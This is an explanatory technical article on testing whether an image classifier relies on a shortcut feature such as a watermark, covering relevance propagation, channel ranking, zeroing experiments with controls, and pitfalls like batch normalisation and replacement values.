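# Zeroing channels to test whether an image classifier depends on a shortcut feature, and what removal does to other classes

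## Shortcut features, channels and the question the test asks

An image classifier assigns a photograph to one class from a fixed list. It learns from photographs labelled with their class, but the labels don't mark which part of the photograph shows that class. If many training photographs of one class carry the same watermark, the classifier can gain accuracy by detecting the watermark as well as the object. A researcher can test how much a trained classifier depends on such a cue by switching off the internal parts that respond to it, one after another, and recording how far the classifier's confidence in each class falls. The conclusions the researcher can draw from that record depend on what those parts are and how they contribute to the classifier's output.

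### From pixels to confidences

The classifiers are convolutional networks. A photograph enters as a grid of numbers, three per pixel, for red, green and blue. The first layer contains filters, which are small grids of learned weights, often three pixels by three. The network slides each filter across the image, and at every position it multiplies the pixels under the filter by the filter's weights and adds up the products. The sum is large where the patch of image matches the filter's pattern. The network then sets negative sums to zero. The result is a map with one number per position, showing where the pattern occurs and how strongly. Researchers call this map a channel, though some papers say "filter" or "unit".

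A layer has many filters and so produces a stack of channels. The filters of the next layer take the whole stack as their input, which is why later channels can respond to combinations: edges that form a stroke, say, or strokes that form a letter. The last layers combine everything in the final stack into one number per class, the logit. Logits have no fixed scale and can be negative, so the network converts them with the softmax function into confidences that lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1:

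confidence in class c = exp(logit of c) ÷ sum of exp(logit) over all classes

Suppose three classes have logits 5, 3 and 1. Their confidences are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. If only the second logit changes, rising from 3 to 4, confidence in the first class drops to 0.721. A fall in confidence can therefore mean that the class's own logit fell or that another class's logit rose. The prediction is the class with the largest logit, so it does not change here.

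### Shortcut features and the watermarked safe

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut feature as one that helps a model on test data resembling the training data but fails when the data change. In its toy example, a small network learns to tell stars from moons. In every training image, the stars are at the top right or bottom left and the moons are in the other two corners. The network scores well on new images with the same arrangement but falls to chance when the shapes change places, because it has learned location rather than shape. An ordinary test set cannot reveal this, since location, shape and even the number of white pixels all predict the correct label there.

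A shortcut feature predicts the label in the training data but does not belong to the class. The artifact is the visible thing that carries this feature. Watermarks are a standard example. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, list them with background textures and colour casts. They point out that validation images usually contain the same artifacts as the training images, so average accuracy overstates how well the model will do on other images.

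Such a cue is also called a Clever Hans feature, after a horse whose owner believed it could do arithmetic. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst traced the horse's hoof-tapping to tiny head movements that its questioners unknowingly made (*Clever Hans*, 1911). In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues applied the name to image classifiers, including one that recognised horses largely by a source tag in the corner of the photograph.

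The following sections use an example from *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022; journal version 2023). The paper examines a pretrained VGG-16, a network with thirteen convolutional layers, in the version with batch normalisation, which rescales each channel's values to keep them in a comparable range. The network was trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. One class is "safe", meaning a strongbox, and the network recognises the safe in a photograph with a watermark across its middle. Achtibat and colleagues looked for the channels that represent the watermark using Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP). Relevance is the share of a class score that an attribution method assigns to a channel or pixel, and CRP traces it back through chosen channels only. Achtibat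 and colleagues then set the channels they had found to zero and concluded that the watermark had helped the prediction but had not decided it.

Models newer and larger than VGG-16 have the same weakness. According to *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025), even foundation models, with billions of parameters and vast, varied training sets, are still prone to learning features that have no causal link to the task.

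### Response, use and need

Evidence that a channel activates on the watermark is not enough to show that the model needs the watermark. That conclusion also depends on separate intermediate claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

A channel responds to the watermark if its values rise where the watermark is. Running the photograph through the network once and looking at the channel's map shows whether they do. To summarise how a channel responds across whole classes, Morcos and colleagues (2018) used a selectivity index in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*. They averaged the channel over all positions, took its mean for the class that activates it most and its mean over all the other classes, and divided the difference between the two means by their sum. A channel with means of 3 and 1 scores 0.5, and one that is equally active for every class scores 0. The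 index measures only what the channel responds to, not what later layers do with its values.

Whether the model uses the response depends on those later layers, whose weights can pass a channel's values on as evidence for a class, against it, or hardly at all. Achtibat and colleagues examined four channels in a late layer of the same type of network, all of which respond to buttons and keys. All four were active on a photograph of a remote control. But when they traced the "remote control" score back, two channels for round buttons contributed positively, a channel for the typical keyboard layout contributed negatively, and channel 446 received no relevance. On laptop photographs the roles were nearly reversed, with the keyboard channel counting for the class and the round-button channels against it. Channel 446 mattered for "typewriter keyboard". So a channel can respond to an image without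 contributing to a given class's score, and whether it contributes depends on which class's score is being explained.

Saying that a model needs the response is a stronger claim still, because it means the prediction would fail without it. A model can use a watermark and still recognise the safe without it if the door and dial provide enough evidence. Several channels may also carry much the same information, so that losing one changes little. Leavitt and Morcos, in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), give this redundancy as a reason it is hard to infer a network's behaviour from its single units.

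Experiments that switch off units one at a time support this, though they disagree about how far. The review *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) reports that removing most units has little effect on accuracy, and that a unit's selectivity is a poor guide to its effect. Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, objected that overall accuracy is the wrong measure for a unit that serves one class. When they measured accuracy on specific classes, they found that selectivity predicted a unit's effect reasonably well. The review reports a correlation of only about 0.22 in magnitude between a unit's selectivity and the largest accuracy loss its removal causes in any one class. Some highly selective units were critical for a class, but many were unimportant. None of this work concerned watermarks, but it shows that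 a unit's strong response can't be taken as a sign that the classifier needs that unit.

### Why a heatmap cannot settle need

Researchers usually start examining a suspect classifier with a heatmap, which colours each pixel by its relevance to the predicted class. On the safe photograph, the heatmap highlights a horizontal band where the watermark lies. This is incomplete evidence that the classifier uses the watermark, because the band also contains the part of the picture under the lettering, and the heatmap doesn't identify which feature the network detected there.

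Attribution does not show whether a classifier needs a cue. In a small invented example, a classifier has two cues for "safe", the watermark and the dial. Both are present, and the score is 1. An attribution method that divides the whole score among the cues, and treats interchangeable cues alike, must give each of them half. Three quite different classifiers fit that description.

| How the classifier combines the cues | Score with both | Watermark's share | Score without the watermark |
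|---|---|---|---|
| Either cue is enough | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| The cues add up | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both cues are required | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The attributions are identical in all three rows. The classifiers differ only in the last column, and filling it in requires removing the watermark and running each classifier again.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a much more general result of this kind for attribution methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output on the image and its average output on some baseline, such as an all-black picture. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two of the most common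 methods, have both properties.

Now suppose someone wants to use such attributions to tell models that ignore a feature near the given image from models that depend on it. Call the test's sensitivity the rate at which it catches the dependent models, and its specificity the rate at which it correctly passes the others, each taken for the least favourable model. For any class of models rich enough to include simple piecewise-linear functions, as neural networks generally are, the theorem gives

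specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

and a coin toss already achieves equality. The proof works by construction: for any attribution value and any local behaviour one cares to name, there is a model that has both. In particular, an attribution of zero does not imply that the output is insensitive to the feature.

This theorem describes the worst case, and trained networks might do better. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten networks per dataset and comparing attributions with the actual effect of changing a feature. On image data, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and three simpler methods performed close to random guessing. However, the features were single pixels changed within a limited range, which is very different from a whole watermark. The theorem also does not directly apply to layer-wise relevance propagation, the method CRP builds on, because that method divides up the score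 itself rather than its difference from a baseline. The arithmetic in the table does apply, to the extent that the method divides up the full score and treats the two cues alike.

Their remedy is to change the feature, query the model again, and repeat. Pfungst had done the equivalent with the horse by fitting it with large blinders and running 102 tests. It gave two correct answers in the 35 tests where it certainly could not see the questioner, and was correct in 89 per cent of the 56 where it could. He set the other 11 aside as undecided. The horse wore the blinders in both conditions, so the failures came from the missing cue and not from any discomfort they caused.

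Zeroing applies the same idea inside the network. The photograph and the learned weights stay as they are. During the run, the researcher replaces one channel's map with zeros, lets the later layers run on the altered stack, and compares the new confidences with the old. Because channels can be redundant, it makes sense to zero further channels without restoring the earlier ones. Unlike painting out the watermark, zeroing a channel can also affect the response to other parts of the picture. A channel that responds to white strokes will respond to any white strokes, so if the safe's dial has white numerals, zeroing the channel may remove part of the response to those too. The test therefore measures dependence on the channels, and it measures dependence on the watermark only as far as the channels represent the watermark and nothing else in the picture.

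### One channel, a thousand classes

If the test shows that a shortcut matters, the obvious next step is to switch off its channels permanently, which is called pruning. Zeroing channels during one run affects only one photograph, but pruning affects every photograph of every class, because all the logits depend on the same channels. The layer in which Achtibat and colleagues found their watermark channels has 512 channels for 1,000 classes, too few to give each class one of its own. A channel that carries a watermark for "safe" may also carry a legitimate feature for another class, and pruning it removes both. Achtibat and colleagues expected such harm, but they inferred it from finding that other classes used one of these channels legitimately. Their zeroing experiment recorded confidences on only a single photograph of a safe.

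## Finding the channels that carry the suspected shortcut

Channels aren't labeled with what they detect, so a researcher has to find the relevant ones before zeroing any. Achtibat and colleagues traced the "safe" score back through the network and measured how much of it reached the watermarked part of the photograph through each channel. They then looked at other photographs to work out what the channels with the largest shares detect.

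### Tracing a score backwards

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which CRP builds on, starts from the logit of one class, here "safe". It divides that logit among the neurons of the layer below, then among those of the next layer down, and so on to the pixels. A neuron here is one position in one channel.

The division follows the forward pass. If neuron i had the value a_i, and its connection to neuron j has the weight w_ij, then i contributed z_ij = a_i · w_ij to j. All the contributions to j add up to z_j. The relevance of j goes back in the same proportions:

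R_i←j = (z_ij ÷ z_j) · R_j

Most neurons feed several others, so the relevance of i is the sum of what comes back from all of them:

R_i = Σ_j R_i←j

Suppose two inputs, with values 2 and 1, both feed neurons j and k. The first input's weights to j and k are 3 and 1, and the second input's are 2 and −1.

| Neuron | Its relevance | Contribution of input 1 | Contribution of input 2 | Relevance to input 1 | Relevance to input 2 |
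|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| j | 4 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| k | 1 | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Total | 5 | | | 5 | 0 |

Input 1 supplied three quarters of the sum in j, so it receives three quarters of j's relevance. Input 2's contribution to k had the opposite sign to k's sum, so it receives a negative amount from k. The total is 5 before and after the step because the rule conserves relevance, though in a real network some of it also goes to the constants that neurons add to their sums. Input 2 ends with zero relevance, although it was active and both neurons used it, because its support for the class through j cancels its opposition through k.

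The plain rule can produce very large relevance values when contributions nearly cancel. If input 2 had contributed −1.9 to k instead of −1, the sum would have been 0.1, and the same unit of relevance would have split into 20 and −19. Practical versions therefore modify the rule, for example by adding a small constant to the denominator. Lapuschkin and colleagues list several variants, which differ in how sparse their maps are and how much negative evidence they keep. Achtibat and colleagues used different rules in different parts of a network. A channel's relevance therefore depends partly on the rules a researcher picks, so the order of channels with similar relevance is unreliable.

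### Restricting the trace to one channel

An ordinary LRP heatmap shows only the sum of the relevance that arrives at a pixel, whichever channels it came through. CRP separates the contributions. When the backward pass reaches the layer of interest, CRP sets the relevance of every channel to zero except the chosen one, and then continues as before:

R_i←j = (z_ij ÷ z_j) · m_j · R_j

where m_j is 1 if neuron j belongs to the chosen channel and 0 if it does not.

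Suppose j and k in the example belong to different channels. Keeping only j's channel gives input 1 a relevance of 3 and input 2 a relevance of 1. Keeping only k's channel gives them 2 and −1. These add up to the ordinary LRP values of 5 and 0, so input 2 has zero relevance in the combined map but nonzero relevance in each separate map.

A researcher can also keep several channels of one layer, which adds their contributions together. Setting conditions in several layers keeps only the relevance that meets every condition. Tracing "safe" through channel 361 already uses two conditions, one at the output and one in the middle of the network.

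This masking acts only on the backward pass, so unlike zeroing it leaves the confidence in "safe" unchanged.

### From a marked region to a ranked list

Ranking channels by their total relevance would mostly find whatever makes a safe look like a safe. Achtibat and colleagues instead restricted the ranking to one part of the picture, a procedure they call local analysis:

1. Run the photograph through the network and compute the heatmap for "safe".
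2. Mark the region of the image to investigate, here the horizontal band with the watermark.
3. For each channel c of the chosen layer, run CRP backwards from "safe" through c alone, down to the pixels.
4. Add up the relevance of the pixels inside the region. If I is the set of those pixels, the channel's score is R_I(c) = Σ R_i(c), summed over every pixel i in I.
5. Rank the channels by this score, highest first.

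The computation is cheap. Covering all 512 channels of VGG-16's last convolutional layer took between 8 and 12 seconds on a single graphics card.

The ranking of channels depends on which region of the image is examined. In a photograph of a tabby cat, the leading channel over the whole image detects cat-like features. The heatmap also has a faint patch over some flowers at the bottom, which none of the leading channels explains. When Achtibat and colleagues marked that patch and ranked the channels again, a channel for flowerpots came first and one for pasture second. They accounted for 6.1 and 5.4 per cent of the relevance in the patch, so even there the evidence was spread over many channels.

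For the safe, the search covered the layer features.30. The channels with the most relevance in the watermark band include 203, 361, 414, 454 and 486. The paper orders them inconsistently and adds channel 483 in one list, so it is better to treat them as a set. The later zeroing test used the top twenty channels.

Ranking channels from the highest score down finds those that support the class, but an artifact can also count against the class. Delzer and Bender trained a classifier to tell smiling from unsmiling faces, using photographs with a watermark whose transparency varied with the label. On one unsmiling face, the mouth supported the correct label, but the bold watermark counted against it. Channels that carried such a watermark would have negative scores, so someone who read only the top of the list would miss them.

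### What the selected channels detect

The ranking shows that a channel matters in the band, but not what it detects there. To find out, researchers usually collect the images that activate the channel most. They run a large set of photographs through the network, sum the channel's values over all positions in each, and look at the top eight or so. Achtibat and colleagues proposed a second collection, ranked by the channel's summed relevance for a class instead of its summed values.

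The images that most activated the watermark channels suggested that they respond to white strokes, and for channel 361 these images included spider webs and whiskers. Nothing in them pointed to watermarks. But the images in which the same channels were most relevant showed mostly written characters.

The collections differ because a channel can respond strongly to an image without affecting the next layer's output. Suppose a later neuron subtracts channel Q from channel P and outputs the result only if it is positive. In one photograph, P is 5 and Q is 6, so the neuron outputs zero and passes back no relevance. In another, P is 3 and Q is 1, so the neuron outputs 2 and P receives relevance. A search by activation picks the first photograph to represent P, although P did not affect the later neuron's output there.

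Channel 350 in another VGG-16 layer shows the same thing on real images. Judging by the images that activate it most, it seems to detect brightly coloured cars, with some bananas and artichokes. But the classes for which it is most relevant are alligator, limousine and crocodile, and the network seems to use it mainly to detect a coarse, greyish texture. On the alligator photograph where it was most relevant, it ranked second in its layer by relevance, with 5.1 per cent of the total absolute relevance. On the ambulance photograph that activated it most, it ranked twenty-seventh, with 0.8 per cent.

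Relevance-based images also depend less on how the researcher summarises a channel. Using a channel's single highest value instead of the sum over positions changed the activation-based images more than the relevance-based ones. One channel's most activating images switched from sea scenes to the legs of long-haired dogs, while its relevance-based images still showed sea scenes.

Someone still has to judge what the eight photographs have in common. In one set, a red spot on a bird's head is the most noticeable feature, but the channel was responding to stripes on the breast. Achtibat and colleagues admit in a footnote that such pictures had misled them too. To address this, they crop each photograph to the area that can influence the most active neuron and black out the parts with little relevance.

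They also tested whether people could use these explanations to spot a shortcut. They trained one classifier to rely on a thick black border around the image and another whose output hardly changed when the border was cropped away. They asked 125 people, in five groups, whether the border had affected particular predictions. The group that saw CRP maps with relevance-based images was right 80.9 per cent of the time, compared with 56.6 per cent for plain LRP heatmaps and 50 per cent for guessing. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the CRP explanations also included short text labels for the channels, some of them edited by the researchers. Even with CRP, people wrongly blamed the border in about 27 per cent of the cases where it had no real influence.

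Both collections help in choosing which channels to zero. The relevance-based images support the claim that the network uses these channels to detect lettering. The activation-based images suggest what else zeroing would remove, including responses to the webs and whiskers that matter for other classes.

### How many channels to take

A minority of channels carry most of the relevance. Achtibat and colleagues measured this with 250 random photographs in layer features.28 of a VGG-16 without batch normalisation. On average, 58 of the 512 channels carried 85 per cent of the positive relevance, 74 carried 90 per cent and 100 carried 95 per cent. About 300 channels did not contribute to a typical prediction. Zeroing even fewer channels, starting with the most relevant, removes most of the confidence.

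These figures do not apply directly to the safe. Layer numbers include every operation in the network, even normalisation, so features.28 is the last of the thirteen convolutional layers in the plain VGG-16, while features.30 in the batch-normalised version is only the tenth. Achtibat and colleagues found that predictions drew on a wider range of channels in a middle layer than in the last one. The figures also describe whole predictions, and a watermark is only part of the evidence for a prediction.

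The twenty channels they chose make up about 4 per cent of the layer. If the list is too short, some of the watermark's signal still gets through and the test understates how much the network depends on it. Adding too many channels brings in some for the door and the dial, so the test overstates the dependence. Instead of fixing the number, one could add channels until they cover a set share of the positive relevance in the marked region, say 90 per cent. In the cat photograph the first two channels covered only 11.5 per cent of the flower patch, so a list built this way could be long.

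A ranking of channels by relevance describes the intact network. After the first few channels are zeroed, inactive neurons may become active, and channels that had no relevance may gain some. Recomputing the ranking after each step would reveal these changes, but the order of zeroing would then depend on the test's own results.

### Which layer to search

Achtibat and colleagues say they picked layers arbitrarily from the lower, middle and upper parts of their networks, for illustration. The choice of layer matters because the same artifact looks different at different depths. In a VGG-16 that classifies skin lesions, they traced the colourful band-aids in some photographs to channel 248 in the last convolutional layer, which detects such band-aids, and to channel 12 in the first, which detects yellow. Zeroing channel 12 would affect the network's response to anything yellow. Early channels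 tend to be general and serve many classes. Later channels are more specific, but each of their neurons draws on a large part of the image, so they are harder to tie to a small region.

Some networks, such as ResNet34, also have skip connections, which let the signal go around layers by adding a layer's input to the output of a later layer. (Some papers call these connections shortcuts, but they are unrelated to shortcut features.) As a result, relevance divides very unevenly between layers. In a ResNet34, about 52 per cent of it passed through one layer on average and only about 0.6 per cent through another. Zeroing every channel in the layer with 0.6 per cent still left the average confidence above 80 per cent. If a researcher looked for a watermark in that layer and found that zeroing had no effect, this would be very weak evidence that the classifier doesn't depend on the watermark.

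Even a well-chosen layer may hold only part of the shortcut. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) tested whether a shortcut is confined to one part of a network. They blended a handwritten digit into the corner of each image in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The digits were random in the clean version and matched the class in 127 of every 128 images in the skewed version. VGG-11, a smaller relative of VGG-16, misclassified 7.2 per cent of clean test images after clean training and 52.4 per cent after skewed training.

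They then divided each network into six blocks of layers and trained versions in which one block learned from clean images and the other five from skewed ones. If one block were responsible for the shortcut, training it on clean images would recover all the lost accuracy. No block did so in any of the four architectures. In VGG-11, the most influential block recovered 53 per cent of the lost accuracy and the next 40 per cent. In the other three networks, the best single block recovered between 49 and 76 per cent. The separate contributions added up to more than 100 per cent in most of the networks, so the blocks were not acting independently.

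Depth still made a difference. When Tsoy and Konstantinov kept progressively more of VGG-11 clean, starting from the input, 72 per cent of the improvement on the watermarked images came with the fourth block. For a different shortcut, between hair colour and gender in portraits, most of the improvement came with the fifth. VGG-11's fourth block is at the same stage as features.30 in VGG-16, between the third and fourth steps that shrink the maps. This only mildly supports looking for the safe's watermark at features.30, because the images and networks were so different.

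Their experiment shows where a network learns a shortcut, which is not quite the same as where a trained network carries it. VGG-16 has no skip connections, so blocking every trace of the watermark at one layer would keep it from the output, wherever the network learned it. But the later layers would still have the weights they learned with the watermark available. When Tsoy and Konstantinov kept the skewed blocks of VGG-11 and trained only the last layer on clean images, they recovered about three quarters of the lost accuracy. The network could evidently still detect much of what mattered about the objects, but the last layer had made too little use of it. Zeroing watermark channels leaves the last layer unchanged, so confidence may fall further than it would if the network could readjust.

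### Channels that also carry the object

The marked band shows part of the safe as well as the watermark, so a channel can score high there by detecting the lettering, the metal surface underneath, or both.

Unrelated channels can easily get onto such a list, as another case from Achtibat and colleagues shows. A VGG-16 recognised "swimming trunks" in a photograph of a man standing in water. Looking at the whole image, they linked three leading channels to the man's upper body, skin and hair, and two more, 22 and 187, to the water. They then marked only his skin and ranked the channels again, and both water channels were among the top six. When they zeroed the channels on this list, confidence in "swimming trunks" fell quickly. They attributed the drop to bare skin, but removing the water channels may have caused some of it.

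The channels behind different regions of an image usually overlap only partly. *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (2026) compares the channels behind an animal's head with those behind its body, in photographs that include cats and dogs. The median overlap was three of the ten leading channels, and a single channel could carry evidence from both regions. The paper arranges relevance in a table with one row per channel and one column per region. Local analysis compares channels within the marked region, so it uses only that region's column. A channel's row shows which other regions its relevance comes from.

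Suppose channel A has 6 units of relevance in the watermark band and 1 elsewhere, while channel B has 7 in the band and 9 elsewhere. The ranking puts B first, although more than half of B's relevance comes from the rest of the picture. Checking where each channel's relevance falls would flag B as doubtful and keep A.

That check cannot separate the lettering from the metal directly beneath it, because both lie in the band. Relevance-based images help because a channel that is most relevant for writing on whistles and mops as well as safes is probably not a detector of safe doors. A more direct check would be to paint out the watermark, run the photograph again and see which channels keep their relevance in the band, since those channels are responding to the safe.

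Zeroing channels that respond to both the watermark and other features makes the watermark look more important than it is. Achtibat and colleagues concluded that the watermark was not decisive, and this error would have made them less likely to reach that conclusion. If they were wrong, it is more likely because they missed some of the watermark's channels.

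## Zeroing the channels and recording class confidence

Once there is a ranked list of channels, the test is a short loop. Each run has one more channel switched off than the last:

1. Run the intact network on the photograph. Record the logit and confidence of every class, and note which classes have the highest confidence.
2. Set the first channel on the list to zero at every position and run the photograph again.
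3. Record the logits and confidences again.
4. Keep that channel at zero, set the next one to zero as well, run the photograph again and record the results.
5. Continue to the end of the list, then plot each class's values against the number of channels zeroed.

Achtibat and colleagues did this with their twenty watermark channels, which takes 21 runs, including one with no channels zeroed. They plotted the confidence of the four classes that scored highest on the photograph. Another class's confidence could rise unnoticed, so it makes sense to save all 1,000 values, which every run already computes.

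The network has to be in evaluation mode, which turns dropout off. Achtibat and colleagues took their ImageNet networks from the PyTorch library. PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.vgg* defines VGG-16 with two dropout layers near the output. During training, dropout switches off a random half of the units it acts on. If it stayed on during the test, confidence would vary from run to run even with no channels zeroed.

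A drop at the seventh step may depend on which channels were zeroed earlier, not just on the seventh. Suppose channels A and B both carry the lettering and either is enough to maintain the class confidence. Zeroing one changes nothing, and zeroing the other then causes the whole drop, so whichever channel comes second appears responsible. The last point on the curve doesn't depend on the order, because the same channels are at zero by then. It therefore supports a claim about the whole set, but the individual steps are weak evidence about single channels.

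### Filter flipping and the controls

The change in confidence is hard to interpret without a comparison. If confidence in "safe" barely changes, the network may have enough other evidence, or twenty channels may be too few to matter in that layer. If confidence drops sharply, the watermark may have been essential, or zeroing any twenty channels may disrupt the network.

Achtibat and colleagues measured the general effect of zeroing with an experiment they call filter flipping, named after pixel flipping, an older test that alters an image's pixels in order of relevance. They tested the last convolutional layer of the plain VGG-16, features.28, on 250 random photographs, using only photographs on which the network's confidence was above 0.5. For each photograph, they ranked all 512 channels by total relevance and zeroed them one after another from the top, dividing each new confidence by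 the starting value. They then repeated this from the bottom of the ranking.

| Average fall from the starting confidence | Channels zeroed, most relevant first | Channels zeroed, least relevant first |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 14 | 508 |
| 90% | 16 | 509 |
| 95% | 20 | 510 |

Zeroing twenty well-chosen channels removed nearly all of the network's confidence in the class. When the channels were zeroed in the reverse order, confidence stayed high until only a handful were left.

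The first of these curves is a positive control. If zeroing the twenty channels most relevant to the whole photograph lowers confidence and zeroing twenty suspected watermark channels does not, the number of channels zeroed can't explain the watermark channels' small effect. The curve also shows how large a fall the test could have detected.

Zeroing the least relevant channels first is a negative control showing that zeroing channels does not in itself destroy a prediction. The control is easy to pass, because many of these channels may already be inactive on the photograph, so zeroing them changes nothing. Others have negative relevance, and Achtibat and colleagues note that zeroing those usually raises confidence in the class. This curve may therefore stay high even if zeroing an ordinary set of active channels would lower confidence.

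A random set of equal size would fill that gap, but the filter-flipping experiment did not include one. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos and colleagues built a curve for random removal by zeroing units in ten random orders and plotting the average accuracy with its spread. For a suspected set of twenty channels, a researcher could draw 99 random sets of twenty from the same layer and compare the falls in confidence. If the suspected set were no different from a random one, it would cause the largest of the 100 falls only about once in 100 tries.

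Even random sets can be too lenient a comparison. A random set of 20 channels from features.28 would contain, on average, only about 2.3 of the 58 channels that carry most of the positive relevance (20 × 58 ÷ 512). Zeroing almost any set chosen by relevance will therefore have a larger effect, whether or not its channels are related to a watermark. A fairer comparison draws the random sets from channels that are about as active on the photograph as the suspected ones, or that have about as much relevance outside the marked region.

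The filter-flipping numbers can't serve as controls for the safe photograph because they come from a different network and a deeper layer. In the two earlier layers that Achtibat and colleagues tested, confidence fell more slowly than in the last layer when they zeroed the most relevant channels first, and sooner when they started with the least relevant. They attribute this to simple features such as edges, which many classes share and can partly replace one another. The layer with the watermark channels lies between those two layers and the last one.

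Batch normalisation probably also affects how much damage zeroing does. Morcos and colleagues trained networks with and without it on CIFAR-10, zeroed growing numbers of channels in random order, and found that the networks with it were consistently and substantially more robust. The safe network's batch normalisation and the shallower layer both suggest that zeroing twenty channels would do less damage in the safe test than the 95 per cent in the table, even if they were the twenty most relevant.

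For the photograph of the safe, Achtibat and colleagues reported only the curve for the watermark channels. It would take little work to add curves for the twenty channels with the most relevance overall, the twenty with the least, and several random sets, by zeroing each group in the same layer on the same photograph.

The table also doesn't show how many predictions changed. If the classifier's confidence in a class falls by 85 per cent, from 0.9 to 0.135, that class can still have the highest confidence among the 1,000 classes.

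### Where the zero goes

"Set the channel to zero" is ambiguous in a network with batch normalisation, because a channel passes through several operations before it reaches the next convolutional layer. In PyTorch's definition of this version of VGG-16, each convolution is followed by batch normalisation and then ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The convolution in features.30 therefore has its batch normalisation in features.31 and its ReLU in features.32.

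Batch normalisation in evaluation mode applies the same formula to every value x in a channel:

output = γ · (x − μ) ÷ σ + β

Here μ and σ are the channel's mean and standard deviation, estimated during training, and γ and β are a scale and a shift that the network learned. If someone sets the output of the convolution to zero, the formula turns that zero into

β − γμ ÷ σ

With μ = −1, σ = 2, γ = 1 and β = 0.1, the result is 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6. ReLU leaves positive values unchanged, so the zeroed channel now has the value 0.6 at every position. An input of zero lies half a standard deviation above the channel's mean, and only inputs of −1.2 or less would have silenced the channel.

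The constant still removes the watermark's signal from the channel, because a map with the same value everywhere doesn't depend on the picture. But it also affects the next layer. If a filter there has nine weights for this channel that add up to 2, the channel adds 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to the filter's sum away from the edges of the map, when it should add nothing. Twenty such channels could raise or lower the logits for reasons unrelated to lettering.

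The size of the problem varies from channel to channel. If μ were 1 instead of −1, the formula would give 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4, which ReLU would turn into zero, so the channel would still output zero as intended. Setting the channel to zero after batch normalisation avoids the problem. This can be done just before or just after ReLU, since ReLU leaves zero unchanged.

Zeroing a filter's weights can cause a similar problem. A convolution usually adds a learned constant, the bias, to each sum, so a channel whose weights are all zero still outputs that constant. Morcos and colleagues avoided this by holding the activations at a fixed value instead of changing the weights.

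It is unclear whether the safe test set the channels to zero before or after batch normalisation. Achtibat and colleagues write that they set each filter's "activation output map" to zero in features.30. Taken literally, this puts the zero before batch normalisation. But before computing relevance, they merge each batch normalisation into a neighbouring layer, adjusting that layer's weights and bias to keep the network's output the same. In the merged network, the output of features.30 is already normalised, so a zero there silences the channel.

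Their software does not resolve this. The package description, PyPI's *zennit crp*, identifies channels by the name of their convolutional layer and includes the merge in its example of computing relevance. But it describes the masks CRP applies in the backward pass, and the test on "safe" needed channels set to zero in the forward pass. If the merge was not in place during those runs, some of the twenty channels may have been stuck at a positive constant, which could have raised or lowered the confidence for "safe".

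Anyone repeating the test can check this by reading the channel's map after features.32, which should contain only zeros. Filter flipping doesn't have this problem, because the plain VGG-16 has no batch normalisation and features.28 is followed directly by ReLU.

### What to put in the channel's place

Zeroing a channel, even at the correct place, assumes that the channel would have been zero if the feature had been absent. This is reasonable for a channel that is inactive on most photographs and active on a few, but less so for one that is always active to some degree.

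Suppose channel Q lies between 4 and 6 for every photograph. A later neuron computes 5 − Q and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise, so its output normally never exceeds 1. Setting Q to zero raises that output to 5, five times the largest value the following layers received from it in training. If the neuron supports "toaster", the logit for "toaster" jumps and confidence in "safe" falls. Most of that fall is caused by the unnatural value of Q, so it does not show that the network depends on whatever Q detects.

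A channel could instead be set to its mean over many photographs. For Q the mean would be about 5, so the neuron would output 0 and nothing unusual would happen. The mean is a poor choice for a channel that is 0 on 95 photographs in 100 and 10 on the other five, because its mean is 0.5, a value it never takes. For a watermark channel, the mean also includes some of the response to watermarks in the photographs used to calculate it.

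Morcos and colleagues compared the two replacements in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. They removed increasing numbers of channels, setting them either to zero or to their mean, calculated separately for each position in the map. Using the mean did significantly more damage, so they set channels to zero in all their other experiments.

Neither replacement depends on the input image, so both remove the same information. The extra damage must therefore come from the replacement value itself, although the comparison does not show how much of the damage from zeroing also comes from the value used. The comparison measured overall accuracy on small images and did not involve a shortcut feature, so it only moderately supports using zero on the watermark channels. Comparing the replacement with each channel's usual range would be a better guide, and a fall in confidence is more convincing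 if it appears with both zero and the mean than with only one of them.

A third option is to copy activations from an image without the artifact. Achtibat and colleagues did this with the skin-lesion classifier that had learned to use colourful band-aids. They ran the network on a picture that showed only skin and averaged each channel over all positions. They then put these averages into the region covered by the band-aid in 25 other pictures, at features.28. The replacement was gradual:

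new value = old value + α · (skin value − old value)

where α rises from 0 to 1. If a channel had the value 8 on the band-aid and 2 on skin, it would pass through 5 at α = 0.5 and reach 2 at α = 1. The score for ordinary moles fell on average as the band-aid disappeared. In a second experiment, they copied band-aid activations into 160 pictures without one, and there the score for moles rose more than that of any other class, while the score for melanoma fell the most.

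The two results support each other. Unnatural activations might lower a score by disrupting the network, but disruption would not obviously raise the score when the band-aid is added and lower it when the band-aid is removed. However, the averaged skin has the same value at every position, unlike real skin, and the borrowed patch may not match the skin around it. The experiment also replaced every channel within one region, so it measured the band-aid's effect at that layer without separating the contributions of individual channels. The safe test instead zeroed selected channels over the whole picture.

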